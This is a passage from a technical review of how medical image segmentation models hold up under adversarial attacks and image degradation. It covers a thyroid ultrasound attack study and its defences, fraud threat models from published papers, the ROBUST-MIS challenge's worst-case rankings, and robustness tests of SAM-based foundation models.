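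Smaller studies meet fewer of the conditions. Paschali and colleagues used one attack method, and *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) used FGSM and PGD. Lu and colleagues' scores most need a second test. Their adversarially trained U-Net kept a Dice score of 0.763 under PGD, but they describe adversarial training as mixing adversarial and clean samples. If their mix resembled the half-and-half batches that failed on photographs, that score could fall sharply under a different attack.

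## A thyroid ultrasound model attacked through its outputs alone (2026)

Most adversarial tests of medical segmentation models have given the attacker the model's weights, which an outsider would rarely have. Dietrich and McShannon attacked a thyroid ultrasound model without them. Their attacker could only submit images and see the resulting masks, yet lowered the mean Dice from 0.76 to 0.47. However, the attacker had some advantages that a real one would lack.

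### The model and the attacks

The data came from a public Stanford collection of ultrasound clips showing 192 thyroid nodules (lumps in the thyroid gland) in 167 patients. Dietrich and McShannon trained a U-Net on 140 nodules, used 21 to decide when to stop training and kept 31 for testing. They attacked only the middle frame of each test clip, so the results come from 31 images.

The attacker could query the model 500 times per image. Each query returned a binary mask, which marks every pixel as nodule or background and gives no probabilities. With no gradients to follow, the attacker tried ten altered images in each of 50 rounds and kept the most damaging one.

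They designed two attacks around the way ultrasound images look:

- The speckle attack imitates the grain that is normal in ultrasound. It adds more grain of a similar kind, mostly near the edge of the mask that the model returned.
- The frequency attack rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns and randomly shifts those of medium fineness, which carry much of the tissue texture.

For comparison, Dietrich and McShannon ran SimBA, a generic query attack that changes one randomly chosen pixel at a time and keeps the change if the Dice score falls. In the table, intensities run from 0 to 1, and the typical change is the root mean square over all pixels, calculated from the total change they report.

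| Attack | Mean Dice | Largest change to a pixel | Typical change | Structural similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Generic (SimBA) | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.001 | over 0.99 |
| Frequency | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.020 | 0.82 |
| Speckle | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.94 |

A developer who tested this model only with the generic attack would have concluded that it was hardly vulnerable. A model can withstand one attack but not another that is better suited to the type of image.

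The three attacks were allowed the same number of queries but changed the image by different amounts. SimBA's total change was equivalent to altering about 34 of 65,536 pixels, so it may have failed more because of the query limit than because the model is robust. The speckle attack changed some pixels by more than eight times the common budget of 8/255, so the Dice score under this attack is not comparable with scores from white-box tests at that budget.

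The size of the change does not fully explain the damage, though. The frequency attack altered the typical pixel almost as much as the speckle attack but did less than half the damage. Concentrating the noise near the nodule's edge may have made the difference, but Dietrich and McShannon did not test the same noise elsewhere in the image. They also did not report a score for random speckle of equal strength, a control like the Rician noise in the brain MRI study. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage came from the attacker's search rather than from heavy speckle alone.

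The speckle attack's effect varied widely between clips, lowering the score by 0.04 on one and 0.78 on another. On average, precision (the share of pixels marked as nodule that are nodule) fell from 0.81 to 0.58, and recall (the share of the nodule that the model marks) fell from 0.76 to 0.52. The model was both missing nodule tissue and marking healthy tissue as nodule. Pixel accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.92, because most of each image is background.

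Dietrich and McShannon suggest that the frequency attack mainly made the model draw nodules too small. Their figures do not clearly support this, because precision fell by 0.10 and recall by 0.08.

### Three defences that leave the model's weights alone

Adversarial training changes the model. Dietrich and McShannon instead tested inference-time defences, which act when the trained model runs, by cleaning up the image or by combining several predictions:

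- Denoising blurs the image slightly and replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.
- Randomised preprocessing makes five copies, rescales and blurs each one by a random amount, and averages the predictions.
- The stochastic ensemble also makes five copies, with random shifts, noise and changes of brightness as well, and gives less weight to predictions that disagree with the majority.

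| Defence | Clean Dice | Clean HD95 (pixels) | Dice under speckle attack | Share of loss recovered | Dice under frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 32.9 | 0.47 | – | 0.65 |
| Denoising | 0.757 | 40.8 | 0.57 | 36% | 0.67 |
| Randomised preprocessing | 0.758 | 37.1 | 0.55 | 29% | 0.67 |
| Stochastic ensemble | 0.761 | 37.3 | 0.55 | 28% | 0.66 |

The defences lowered Dice on clean images by at most about 0.003, but they still changed the contours. With denoising, recall on clean images rose from 0.76 to 0.81 and precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76, so the model drew larger nodules. These two changes cancel out in the Dice score. The distance between contours, HD95, rose by 8 pixels, although one clip with a small, fragmented nodule accounts for much of the variation in this measure. A clinic that tracks nodule size would want to know about this shift before using the denoiser.

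All three defences recovered a statistically significant part of the Dice score lost to the speckle attack, mostly by finding missed nodule tissue. HD95 did not improve, at 47.6 pixels without a defence and between 48.3 and 49.6 with one.

No defence produced a significant gain against the frequency attack. Dietrich and McShannon concluded in their February 2026 preprint that the defences did not mitigate this attack. In the published version, they call the result inconclusive, because a test on 31 images had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects as small as those observed. The confidence interval for randomised preprocessing runs from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.07, and a gain of 0.07 would reverse more than half of the drop the attack caused. They would have needed roughly 530 clips for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed for denoising.

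A few lines of preprocessing can change Dice under attack by 0.10, so a hospital is choosing a model together with its defences. For example, a rival model that scored 0.50 under the speckle attack would beat the U-Net without denoising but lose to the U-Net with it, unless denoising helped the rival too. Testing models without their defences can therefore rank them in the wrong order, and a fair comparison tests each one with the preprocessing it will have in use. Dietrich and McShannon tested only one network, so their results do not show which architectures gain most from these defences.

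### Advantages a real attacker would not have

Dietrich and McShannon described the attacker's constraints as realistic in their preprint. In the published paper, they instead call the experiment an "oracle-assisted" stress test, because the attacker guided the search by calculating the Dice score against the radiologist's outline of the nodule after each query. A real attacker would not normally have this outline.

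A real attacker could try to push the mask as far as possible from the model's first output, as Dietrich and McShannon suggest. This is probably a reasonable substitute when the first output is good. It would work less well on nodules the model already outlines badly, but the attacker has less to gain on those.

In another respect, the test favoured the defences. Dietrich and McShannon made the adversarial images against the undefended model and then passed them through each defence. They justify this as representing a hospital that adds a defence without the attacker's knowledge. But anyone querying the deployed system would receive masks produced with the defence in place, so the search would adapt to it even if the attacker did not know it existed. The recovery figures are therefore best read as upper limits.

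No radiologist looked at the altered images. A structural similarity of 0.94 suggests that the speckle attack is subtle, but not that a trained reader would miss it. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested both human readers and a model in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. The altered mammograms deceived both, according to Health Imaging's *Staged cyberattack altering mammography images deceives both AI and radiologists*. Those alterations changed the diagnostic content of the image, so the result is little evidence of whether a sonographer would notice extra speckle. A sonographer might also notice that one frame of a clip looked different from its neighbours, or that the outline jumped, but Dietrich and McShannon did not test for either.

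An attacker could plausibly get this query access. The paper cites cloud services that accept uploaded images and return segmentations, and hospital image archives with built-in AI. A simple script could send 500 queries, although rate limits would slow it down.

To harm a patient, an attacker with query access must also get the altered image to a model whose output someone relies on. Uploading a doctored scan to a cloud service produces a bad contour only for that scan. To corrupt another patient's contour, the attacker must replace that patient's scan between the scanner and the model. The plausible attackers are therefore intruders who can change stored scans and people whose job already includes submitting images.

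### Who would gain from altering a scan

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) are mainly concerned with the people who submit images. Their *Science* article, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, is still the best-known case for taking the threat seriously. They start with the financial motive, noting that US insurers and healthcare providers already fight over billing codes and citing an estimate that medical fraud is a $250 billion industry.

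Their main example is an insurer that pays for a mole's removal only if a classifier judges the mole malignant. A dishonest clinic might first send photographs of other patients' moles. Once the insurer starts checking that the images belong to the right patient, the clinic would next alter the real photograph imperceptibly.

Regulators have shown interest in letting algorithms measure how patients respond to treatment, so a company could also cheat in a drug trial by adding adversarial noise to the scans taken after treatment. Of the scenarios that Finlayson and colleagues describe, this one is closest to segmentation, because a model that outlined tumours too small on those scans would make a drug look effective. The company would need an attack that reliably shrinks the outlines. The thyroid attacks only lowered Dice, and the speckle attack made the model both miss tissue and mark spurious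 tissue, so they do not show that this kind of fraud would work.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives technical reasons why medicine might be an easy target. Specialists often disagree about the right answer, so an attacker who alters only borderline cases is hard to catch. Hospital software changes slowly, so known weaknesses persist. Many medical models also start from the same few pretrained networks, which should help attacks transfer between them. That last reason concerned classifiers, and among the six volumetric segmentation models, the compression attack often transferred but pixel attacks mostly did not.

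Radiologists have since begun writing about adversarial attacks. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) reviews attacks on segmentation, diagnosis, image reconstruction and report writing, and lists patient harm, disrupted operations and loss of trust as possible consequences. The same year, the American College of Radiology (ACR) published a white paper on cybersecurity jointly with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). According to Radiology Business' summary, *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity guidance*, the white paper recommends monitoring for adversarial threats to AI, but most of its advice concerns staff training, layered safeguards and keeping a department running during an outage.

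### The argument that attackers have easier options

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system that someone would want to attack and where the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. They found no compelling example. Their best-known illustration concerns stop signs, which researchers had altered to fool the vision systems of self-driving cars. Such alterations take effort and expertise, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

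Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that altering a hospital scan undetected, so that a model changes a diagnosis, takes far more effort than altering the medical record. They rate white-box attacks of this kind as impractical because someone who knows that much about the victim's systems probably has simpler ways to do damage. The same objection also applies to segmentation, since an intruder who can replace a scan on its way to the model may well be able to edit the finished contour without needing 500 queries.

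This argument is strong when the attacker is an intruder but much weaker when the attacker is someone who submits images. The clinic in the mole example controls only the photograph, not the insurer's records or model, and the insurer wants the photograph because it does not trust the clinic's paperwork. The clinic could more simply submit another patient's image, but Finlayson and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can be as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could check a submitted image against earlier ones of the same patient.

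Even then, the altered image only has to look like a genuine scan of the right patient, because the insurer has never seen the original. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' criticism of very small perturbation budgets. It also makes the speckle attack more worrying than its large pixel changes suggest, because extra grain can pass for an ordinary poor-quality ultrasound image.

Raff and colleagues themselves consider black-box attacks on a model's inputs realistic, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. They disagree more about whether robustness is worth its drawbacks. Raff and colleagues' simplest calculation assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, every attack on a robust one fails, and all errors are equally harmful. The most accuracy worth giving up is then the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of its inputs that are adversarial. If the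 ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are adversarial, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth choosing. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, it must be at least 94.99% accurate. A larger sacrifice is justified if attacks do more harm than other errors, and a smaller one if the cost of training the robust model is included.

### The record so far, and protection outside the model

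There appears to be no documented case of someone altering a scan to mislead a segmentation model in a working hospital. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no one had yet found advanced adversarial attacks in health care. In 2023, Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, none involving medicine.

Hospitals report a different kind of attack. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Keen, September 2026), a conference report, cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025. Po-Hao Chen, lead author of the ACR and SIIM white paper, told the conference that there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments.

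The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack on a contour would look like an ordinary model error, and the thyroid model made many of those on clean images. Still, a hospital that segments its own scans on its own network has more reason to worry about ransomware than adversarial speckle. The risk of an adversarial attack is greater where the person submitting the image profits from the result. White-box scores also matter more when the model's weights are public, because an attacker can get them without breaking in.

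Some protections do not depend on the choice of model. Finlayson and colleagues propose computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the image file, at the moment of capture and comparing it with the hash of the file that reaches the algorithm. In practice, changing even one pixel changes the hash, so this check would expose both ultrasound attacks however natural the images looked. It would miss anything done before capture, such as holding the camera at a chosen angle, and it requires systems that can store the hashes securely.

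Raff and colleagues recommend restricting who can obtain predictions and checking a random sample of them by hand. If experts examined 300 randomly chosen scans and ruled out tampering in all of them, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its scans were adversarial. This limit is loose, because by the calculation above, an attack rate of just under 1% would still justify giving up almost a full percentage point of accuracy.

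## A surgical instrument challenge that kept two rankings

ROBUST-MIS 2019 was a competition to segment surgical instruments in video of keyhole surgery. Robustness there meant performance on the hardest natural images, such as frames with small, fast-moving or overlapping instruments, rather than on images altered to cause errors. In *Comparative validation of multi-instance instrument segmentation in endoscopy*, Roß, Reinke and colleagues (2021) ranked the algorithms once for accuracy and once for this kind of robustness. The team that won on accuracy came fourth on robustness.

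### Three tests, each further from the training data

The organisers collected 10,040 annotated frames from 30 bowel operations at Heidelberg University Hospital. They used 5,983 for training and divided the rest among three test stages. Ten teams competed in binary segmentation, which required separating instruments from background, and seven in multi-instance segmentation, which also required telling the instruments apart. Teams submitted their software without seeing the test frames, and knew the third type of operation only as "unknown surgery".

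| Stage | Frames | Source | Median team's mean Dice | Median team's 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 663 | The same operations as the training frames | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 514 | New patients, same two types of surgery | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 2,880 | New patients, a type of surgery absent from training | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The scores are for binary segmentation. The last column, calculated from the published results for each team, shows the 5th percentile, the Dice score that the worst 5% of frames do not exceed. Mean Dice fell by only 0.03 from the first stage to the third, but the 5th percentile fell by 0.41. Most of the 0.41 drop came in the second stage, when the patients were new but the type of surgery was the same.

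Stage 1 is a weak test of generalisation because its frames come from the same videos as the training data. *ROBUST-MIPS*, a later dataset built on these frames, uses stage 1 for validation and only stages 2 and 3 for testing. Stage 3 is an external test because the procedure is new, but the hospital and camera model are the same. Roß and colleagues also warn that all three procedures are colorectal and that a rectal resection includes parts of a sigmoid resection, the "unknown" surgery. Performance could drop further on less similar operations.

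A medical student with six years of labelling experience annotated the stage 2 frames and scored a mean of 0.91, barely above the best algorithm's 0.90. The gap was much wider at the 5th percentile, where the student scored 0.73 and the algorithm 0.54.

### How the two rankings work

Roß, Reinke and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019*, set out both rules. The accuracy ranking compares every algorithm with every other:

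1. For algorithms A and B, subtract B's Dice score from A's on each frame.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their sign, so that the smallest gets rank 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the frames on which A did better. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether this sum is larger than chance would explain, at the 5% level.
4. Rank the algorithms by how many others they significantly beat.

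The robustness ranking needs no pairwise tests:

1. Sort each algorithm's Dice scores from lowest to highest.
2. Find the 5th percentile, the score that separates the worst 5% of frames from the rest.
3. Rank the algorithms by this score.

In both rankings, a missing result counts as 0. Otherwise, a team could improve its position by returning nothing for difficult frames. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* investigates whether teams could exploit the handling of missing data in this way.

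The Wilcoxon test limits the influence of large failures because it uses the rank of each difference, not its size. Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm B in Dice by 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09 on nine frames, then misses an instrument and loses by 0.90 on the tenth. The nine wins have ranks that sum to 45, and the loss has rank 10. A beats B significantly (p = 0.042), although its mean Dice is 0.045 lower. The test therefore favors an algorithm that is usually slightly better, even if it occasionally fails badly.

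### Where the rankings disagree

The table shows the results for binary segmentation in stage 3.

| Team | Mean Dice | Median Dice | 5th percentile | Accuracy rank | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fisensee | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 1 | 4 |
| haoyun | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 2 | 1 |
| CASIA_SRL | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 3 | 2 |
| Uniandes | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 4 | 5 |
| caresyntax | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 5 | 7 |
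| SQUASH | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6 | 6 |
| www | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 7 | 3 |
| Djh | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 8 | 7 |
| VIE | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 9 | 7 |
| NCT | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 10 | 7 |

The team fisensee, which used a U-Net design inspired by nnU-Net, significantly beat all nine rivals, but its mean Dice was slightly below haoyun's. As in the example, fisensee did a little better than haoyun on a typical frame but much worse on its worst frames.

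The contrast is even sharper between caresyntax and www, which both averaged 0.85 but had 5th percentiles of 0 and 0.49. (Another table in the paper gives 0.52 for www, which would put it level with haoyun.) The organisers note that www may have had an advantage because the team visually checked its method on frames from an earlier surgical challenge.

An algorithm with a 5th percentile of 0 scored 0 on at least one frame in 20. *Segmenting Medical Instruments in Minimally Invasive Surgeries using AttentionMask* (2022) points out that such an algorithm can still find instruments. On half of the frames, caresyntax scored 0.94 or more.

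Despite these reversals, the two rankings broadly agree. Their Spearman correlation is +0.73, whereas the correlations between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD in the six-model study were all about −0.5 or −0.6. Part of the agreement comes from three weak teams near the bottom of both rankings. Without them, the correlation falls to +0.43. The rankings also agree partly because they use the same scores on the same frames, whereas an adversarial test creates new images.

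In multi-instance segmentation, the Dice rankings for accuracy and robustness are almost unrelated, with a correlation of +0.05 across seven teams. The team fisensee came first for accuracy but fifth for robustness. Its 5th-percentile Dice score was 0.17, compared with 0.31 for www.

The way fisensee separated instruments probably explains much of this. The method first marks all instrument pixels and then treats each connected region as one instrument, because instruments often do not touch. When two do touch, it merges them. If each covers 100 pixels, the merged region of 200 pixels scores 0.67 against one instrument and the other instrument scores 0, for an average of 0.33. The method's mean Dice fell from 0.82 on frames with one instrument to 0.45 on frames with more than three.

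Roß and colleagues examined the 100 worst cases and found that all the methods struggled with small, transparent, fast-moving, crossing and partly hidden instruments. Blood, reflections and uneven lighting caused no major problems.

### Why the robustness ranking is less stable

A low percentile depends on relatively few frames. The organisers removed frames without instruments from the segmentation tasks, which left about 2,200 in stage 3, so about 110 frames lie below the 5th percentile. Scores are also thinly spread in this range, which makes the percentile sensitive to which frames happen to be in the test set. For n independent frames, the standard error of the percentile at fraction p is approximately

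$$SE\approx\frac{1}{f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where f is the density of scores near that percentile, meaning the share of frames per unit of Dice. Half of haoyun's scores lie between 0.90 and 0.96, so f is about 8 near the median and the standard error there is only about 0.001. Between 0.52 and 0.90 the density averages about 0.5, and below 0.52 it averages about 0.1. The standard error of haoyun's 5th percentile is therefore probably between 0.01 and 0.05.

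The top three teams' scores of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49 are too close to determine their order. The 0.18 gap between haoyun and fisensee is much harder to attribute to chance, at least if the frames are independent.

The frames are not independent. To reach 10,000 frames, the organisers took extra ones at one-second intervals around changes of surgical phase in seven of the 30 operations. These extra frames make up 56% of the dataset, and neighbouring ones often show nearly the same scene. One awkward view can therefore cause a run of failures, and the ten patients in stage 3 provide much less information than 2,200 separate patients would.

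Roß and colleagues used a bootstrap to test how stable the rankings were. They drew 1,000 new test sets at random from the original cases, allowing repeats, and ranked the algorithms on each. The robustness ranking changed more than the accuracy ranking, and they suggest the low percentile as one possible reason. The bootstrap probably makes both rankings look more stable than they are, because each case was a single frame and frames from the same patient are similar. Drawing whole patients instead would account for that similarity.

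Errors in the reference annotations can also affect the lowest scores. In *Heidelberg colorectal data set for surgical data science*, which describes the data behind the challenge, five annotators outlined the same 34 instruments. Their median agreement was a Dice score of 0.96, but the mean was 0.88, mainly because someone had missed an instrument. The organisers reviewed the final annotations in several rounds, but any remaining omission would give a correct algorithm a low score.

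The choice of percentile matters as well. At the 25th percentile, fisensee leads haoyun by 0.91 to 0.90. A higher percentile is more stable but less sensitive to serious failures, while the 1st percentile would depend on about 22 frames. Developers should choose the percentile before they see the results, based on how often they could tolerate a bad contour.

The order also depends on the test stage. At the 5th percentile, fisensee led in the first two stages, with 0.76 and 0.54. Haoyun came sixth and then third in those stages, and came first only on the new type of surgery. A hospital that tested worst-case performance on familiar types of surgery would have chosen fisensee on that criterion too.

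### Two rankings instead of one score

Keeping the rankings separate shows where they disagree. If the software only estimates how long each instrument was in use, occasional failures may average out, and fisensee's better performance on typical frames could matter more. If the output guides a robot during surgery, losing an instrument in even a few frames could be dangerous, which favours haoyun.

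A single score would hide part of this difference. Averaging the two ranks gives haoyun 1.5 and gives fisensee and CASIA_SRL 2.5 each, although their 5th percentiles are 0.34 and 0.50. Ranks also hide the size of the gaps between models. First and third place for robustness are 0.03 apart, while third and fourth are 0.15 apart. A hospital choosing a model should look at the scores as well as the ranks.

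However, separate rankings may not produce a single winner. ROBUST-MIS had nine rankings across its three tasks, partly because it also ranked the segmentation algorithms by how closely their contours matched the reference. The organisers could award a prize for each ranking, but a hospital that wants one model still needs a rule for combining the criteria. A developer can also advertise whichever ranking its model won.

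### What later challenges measure

Papers that reused the dataset often kept its rule of ranking methods by worst-case performance. *Real-time Instance Segmentation of Surgical Instruments using Attention and Multi-scale Feature Fusion* (2021) used the 5th percentile and checked the ranking with 1,000 bootstrap samples.

*KPIs 2024 Challenge* (2025), on segmenting the kidney's filtering units in microscope images, examines "ranking robustness", meaning whether the order of the algorithms changes with the ranking method. It also measures stability with Kendall's tau, which is the share of algorithm pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The median was 0.91, so about 96% of pairs kept their order. Even a stable ranking can put an algorithm that occasionally fails severely in first place.

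The same challenge applies a Holm correction, which makes the tests stricter when there are many of them. Comparing each pair of ten algorithms in both directions takes 90 tests. If all ten were equally good, an uncorrected 5% threshold would produce four or five significant results on average.

*TriALS* (2026), a challenge on segmenting liver lesions in CT, reports performance separately for test scans from China, Egypt and an external centre. On contrast-enhanced scans, the same method ranked first at all three, with mean Dice scores of 0.72, 0.79 and 0.75. The top four places were stable under bootstrapping. Results by centre show whether a model fails at a particular hospital, but each centre's mean can still hide a few very bad contours. Scores that pooled all the scans were consistently higher than averages over individual cases, because large lesions outweighed failures on small ones.

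These examples do not suggest that a separate worst-case ranking has become standard, but the idea still appears in research on methods. *RankSEG-RMA* (2025) averages the scores of the worst 5% or 10% of images instead of reporting the score at the cut-off, which better shows how severe the failures are. With 100 images, one model might score 0 on four and 0.50 on the fifth-worst, while another scores between 0.45 and 0.50 on its worst five. If the 5th percentile is taken as the fifth-lowest score, both models get 0.50, but their averages over the worst five are 0.10 and nearly 0.50.

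Developers could apply either measure to Dice scores under attack, where the mean can also hide wide variation, as it did in the thyroid study. However, that study had 31 images, so the worst 5% is only one or two of them. A reliable worst-case score under attack would need a much larger test set.

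## Foundation models on degraded images: is ordinary robustness the same thing?

ROBUST-MIS tested algorithms on difficult frames from real operations. More often, researchers degrade images artificially, with noise, blur or simulated scanner faults, and much of the recent work of this kind concerns foundation models. The evidence suggests that a good result on such a test does not mean a model would also withstand an attack. On abdominal CT, random noise with a typical size three times the usual attack budget left one foundation model's accuracy almost unchanged, but an attack close to the usual budget lowered the Dice score of a fine-tuned version of the same model from 0.82 to 0.05.

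### Models that segment whatever the user indicates

Most of the models described so far label a fixed list of structures. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, instead outlines whatever object a user indicates with a prompt, usually a click on it or a box around it. An image encoder converts the image into features, a prompt encoder does the same for the click or box, and a small decoder combines the two into a mask. Meta trained SAM on more than a billion masks from everyday photographs.

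Researchers have since adapted SAM for medicine. *Zero-Shot Vertebral Instance Segmentation on DICOM Spine Radiographs* describes MedSAM as a version of SAM fine-tuned on 1,570,263 medical image-mask pairs from ten imaging types, with an emphasis on box prompts. According to *LDFSAM*, the developers of SAM-Med2D used millions of 2D medical images and masks and retrained both the encoder and the decoder. *LDFSAM* notes that SAM's accuracy on medical images depends strongly on the type and position of the prompt.

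### Fine-tuning strategies on clean and degraded images

*MedFM-Robust*, from May 2026, defines 40 kinds of perturbation for eight types of imaging. Twelve are general, such as noise, blur, rotation and JPEG compression. The other 28 imitate faults specific to medical imaging, such as metal streaks in CT, ghosting in MRI and acoustic shadows in ultrasound. A search adjusts the strength of each perturbation until the degraded image's structural similarity to the original falls within a target range. There are five severity levels, with target ranges from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe.

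The segmentation tests used 19 of the 40 perturbations on MedSAM and SAM-Med2D. The models had to outline skin lesions, brain tumours, bowel polyps, and the optic disc and cup, two structures at the back of the eye. The main comparison is between ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while other strategies update only the encoder or the decoder, or insert small new layers called adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a layer's original weights W and learns a correction to them:

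$$W'=W+BA$$

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so together they contain few numbers. For a layer with 768 × 768 weights and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824.

The table shows IoU averaged over the five structures. The degraded scores come from subtracting the published drops from the clean scores.

| Strategy | MedSAM, clean | MedSAM, general perturbations | MedSAM, medical perturbations | SAM-Med2D, clean | SAM-Med2D, general perturbations | SAM-Med2D, medical perturbations |
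|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.910 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.876 |
| Adapter | – | – | – | 0.880 | 0.846 | 0.851 |
| Encoder only | 0.899 | 0.880 | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.835 | 0.841 |
| Decoder and prompt | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.862 | 0.830 | 0.836 |
| Decoder only | 0.898 | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.861 | 0.829 | 0.835 |
| LoRA | 0.833 | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.767 | 0.715 | 0.710 |

The strategies rank in the same order on degraded images as on clean ones, apart from near-ties. LoRA came last in all 20 combinations of model, structure and perturbation group. Full fine-tuning came first in 19 and was 0.003 behind the leaders in the other. A developer who chose a strategy by clean accuracy alone would have made the same choice after testing on degraded images. The most accurate strategy on clean images also does best on degraded ones, although the paper describes "a clear trade-off"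 between accuracy and robustness.

The main result is that LoRA lost nearly twice as much IoU as full fine-tuning, 0.048 compared with 0.025. Most of this difference comes from SAM-Med2D, where general perturbations reduced IoU by 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning. For MedSAM, the losses were 0.025 with LoRA and 0.021 with full fine-tuning. Even in SAM-Med2D, about 80% of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning on degraded images was already present on clean ones.

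Nine of the 15 most damaging perturbations were specific to medicine. Medical perturbations make up 28 of the benchmark's 40 types, so they were not overrepresented among the most damaging unless the 19 types used for segmentation included relatively few of them. They are still worth including in a test, because a set of general corruptions would miss them.

### The type of prompt can change the ranking

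Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RobustMedSAM*, combined the encoder from MedSAM with the decoder from RobustSAM, a version of SAM trained on 688,000 artificially corrupted photographs, to try to make a medical model that tolerates poor images. They trained only the decoder, using 35 medical datasets and 12 kinds of degradation. The table shows mean Dice on six of the datasets, with prompts taken from the reference masks.

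| Model | Clean, three points | Degraded, three points | Degraded, box |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.621 | 0.613 | 0.691 |
| MedSAM | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.801 |
| RobustMedSAM | 0.620 | 0.719 | 0.804 |

On degraded images, MedSAM scores far below the original SAM when prompted with points, but 0.11 above it when prompted with boxes. MedSAM's training used only boxes, and it does just as badly with points on clean images, so its point-prompt score of 0.201 reflects the unfamiliar prompt, not the degradation. Measuring robustness by the drop in score from clean to degraded images would therefore make MedSAM with point prompts look perfectly robust.

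When prompted with boxes, MedSAM and RobustMedSAM have almost the same average score across six datasets, but only because MedSAM scored 0.244 on one set of microscope images, where RobustMedSAM scored 0.505. On the other five datasets, MedSAM averages 0.89 and RobustMedSAM 0.85. A clinic should therefore compare models on its own type of image, using the prompts that its staff or software will supply.

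RobustMedSAM's lead with point prompts also needs careful interpretation. The model scored 0.10 higher on degraded images than on clean ones, and did better on the degraded images in all six datasets. This is odd for a test of robustness, and probably happened because training penalised segmentation errors only on the degraded copy of each image. On clean scans with point prompts, a hospital would get no better contours from RobustMedSAM than from SAM. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no other model in the comparison was trained on degraded medical images, so the gain may come from that training rather than from combining the two models. On six datasets held out of training, the lead over SAM on degraded images shrank from 0.106 to 0.038.

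### One organ survives mild noise, and some tumours vanish under artefacts

Basu (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, tested SAM on 1,051 CT slices of the spleen from 41 patients. The ten test conditions imitated differences between scanners through mild blur, noise, lower resolution, and changes in contrast and brightness. Mean Dice was 0.915 on the original slices and stayed between 0.913 and 0.922 under all ten conditions. It rose slightly in eight of them, probably because smoothing removed fine noise.

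The test was easy because Basu drew each box from the reference mask, so the prompt included the exact position and extent of the spleen. For a perfectly round organ, filling in such a box would score 0.88. Basu describes the results as an upper limit, since a box from a clinician or a detection program would be less exact.

Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep-learning segmentation model*, found much greater harm with a 3D U-Net, which takes no prompts. They trained it on PET/CT scans of 474 patients with head and neck cancer and tested it on 50 others. They degraded the CT and the PET separately, in six ways at three strengths, to make 36 altered versions of each patient's scans. Blur, ghosting and motion lowered the median Dice by less than 0.05. Spike noise, which puts stripes across the image, and bias fields, which make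 brightness drift, sometimes caused the model to miss a tumour completely.

Two radiation oncologists then judged whether the contours were usable, with some correction if necessary. For primary tumours, the share they accepted barely changed, from 79.7% on original scans to 77.8% on degraded ones. For tumours in the lymph nodes, it fell from 73.4% to 27.9%. The exact size of this fall is uncertain because the degraded group contained only 18 patients, chosen to represent the three most damaging artefacts, and they were not the same patients as in the original group. Still, averaging the two kinds of tumour would have hidden much of the fall.

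### Attacks on promptable models

Attacks on SAM also depend on the prompt. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, found on everyday photographs that attacks computed for a point prompt often fail when the user draws a box, and the reverse. They designed an attack that works on both:

1. Switch off each channel of the encoder's output in turn and measure how much the mask changes.
2. Find the five most important channels for points and the five most important for boxes, and keep those that appear in both lists.
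3. Change the image to push these shared channels towards values that disrupt the mask.

An attack counted as successful only if the new mask had an IoU below 0.5 with the original mask under both point and box prompts. With a budget of 16/255 on COCO, a standard photograph collection, the combined attack succeeded on 60.2% of images, compared with 35.7% for the box attack and 11.4% for the point attack. SAM 2, Meta's later version, was harder to attack, with a success rate of 32.8%.

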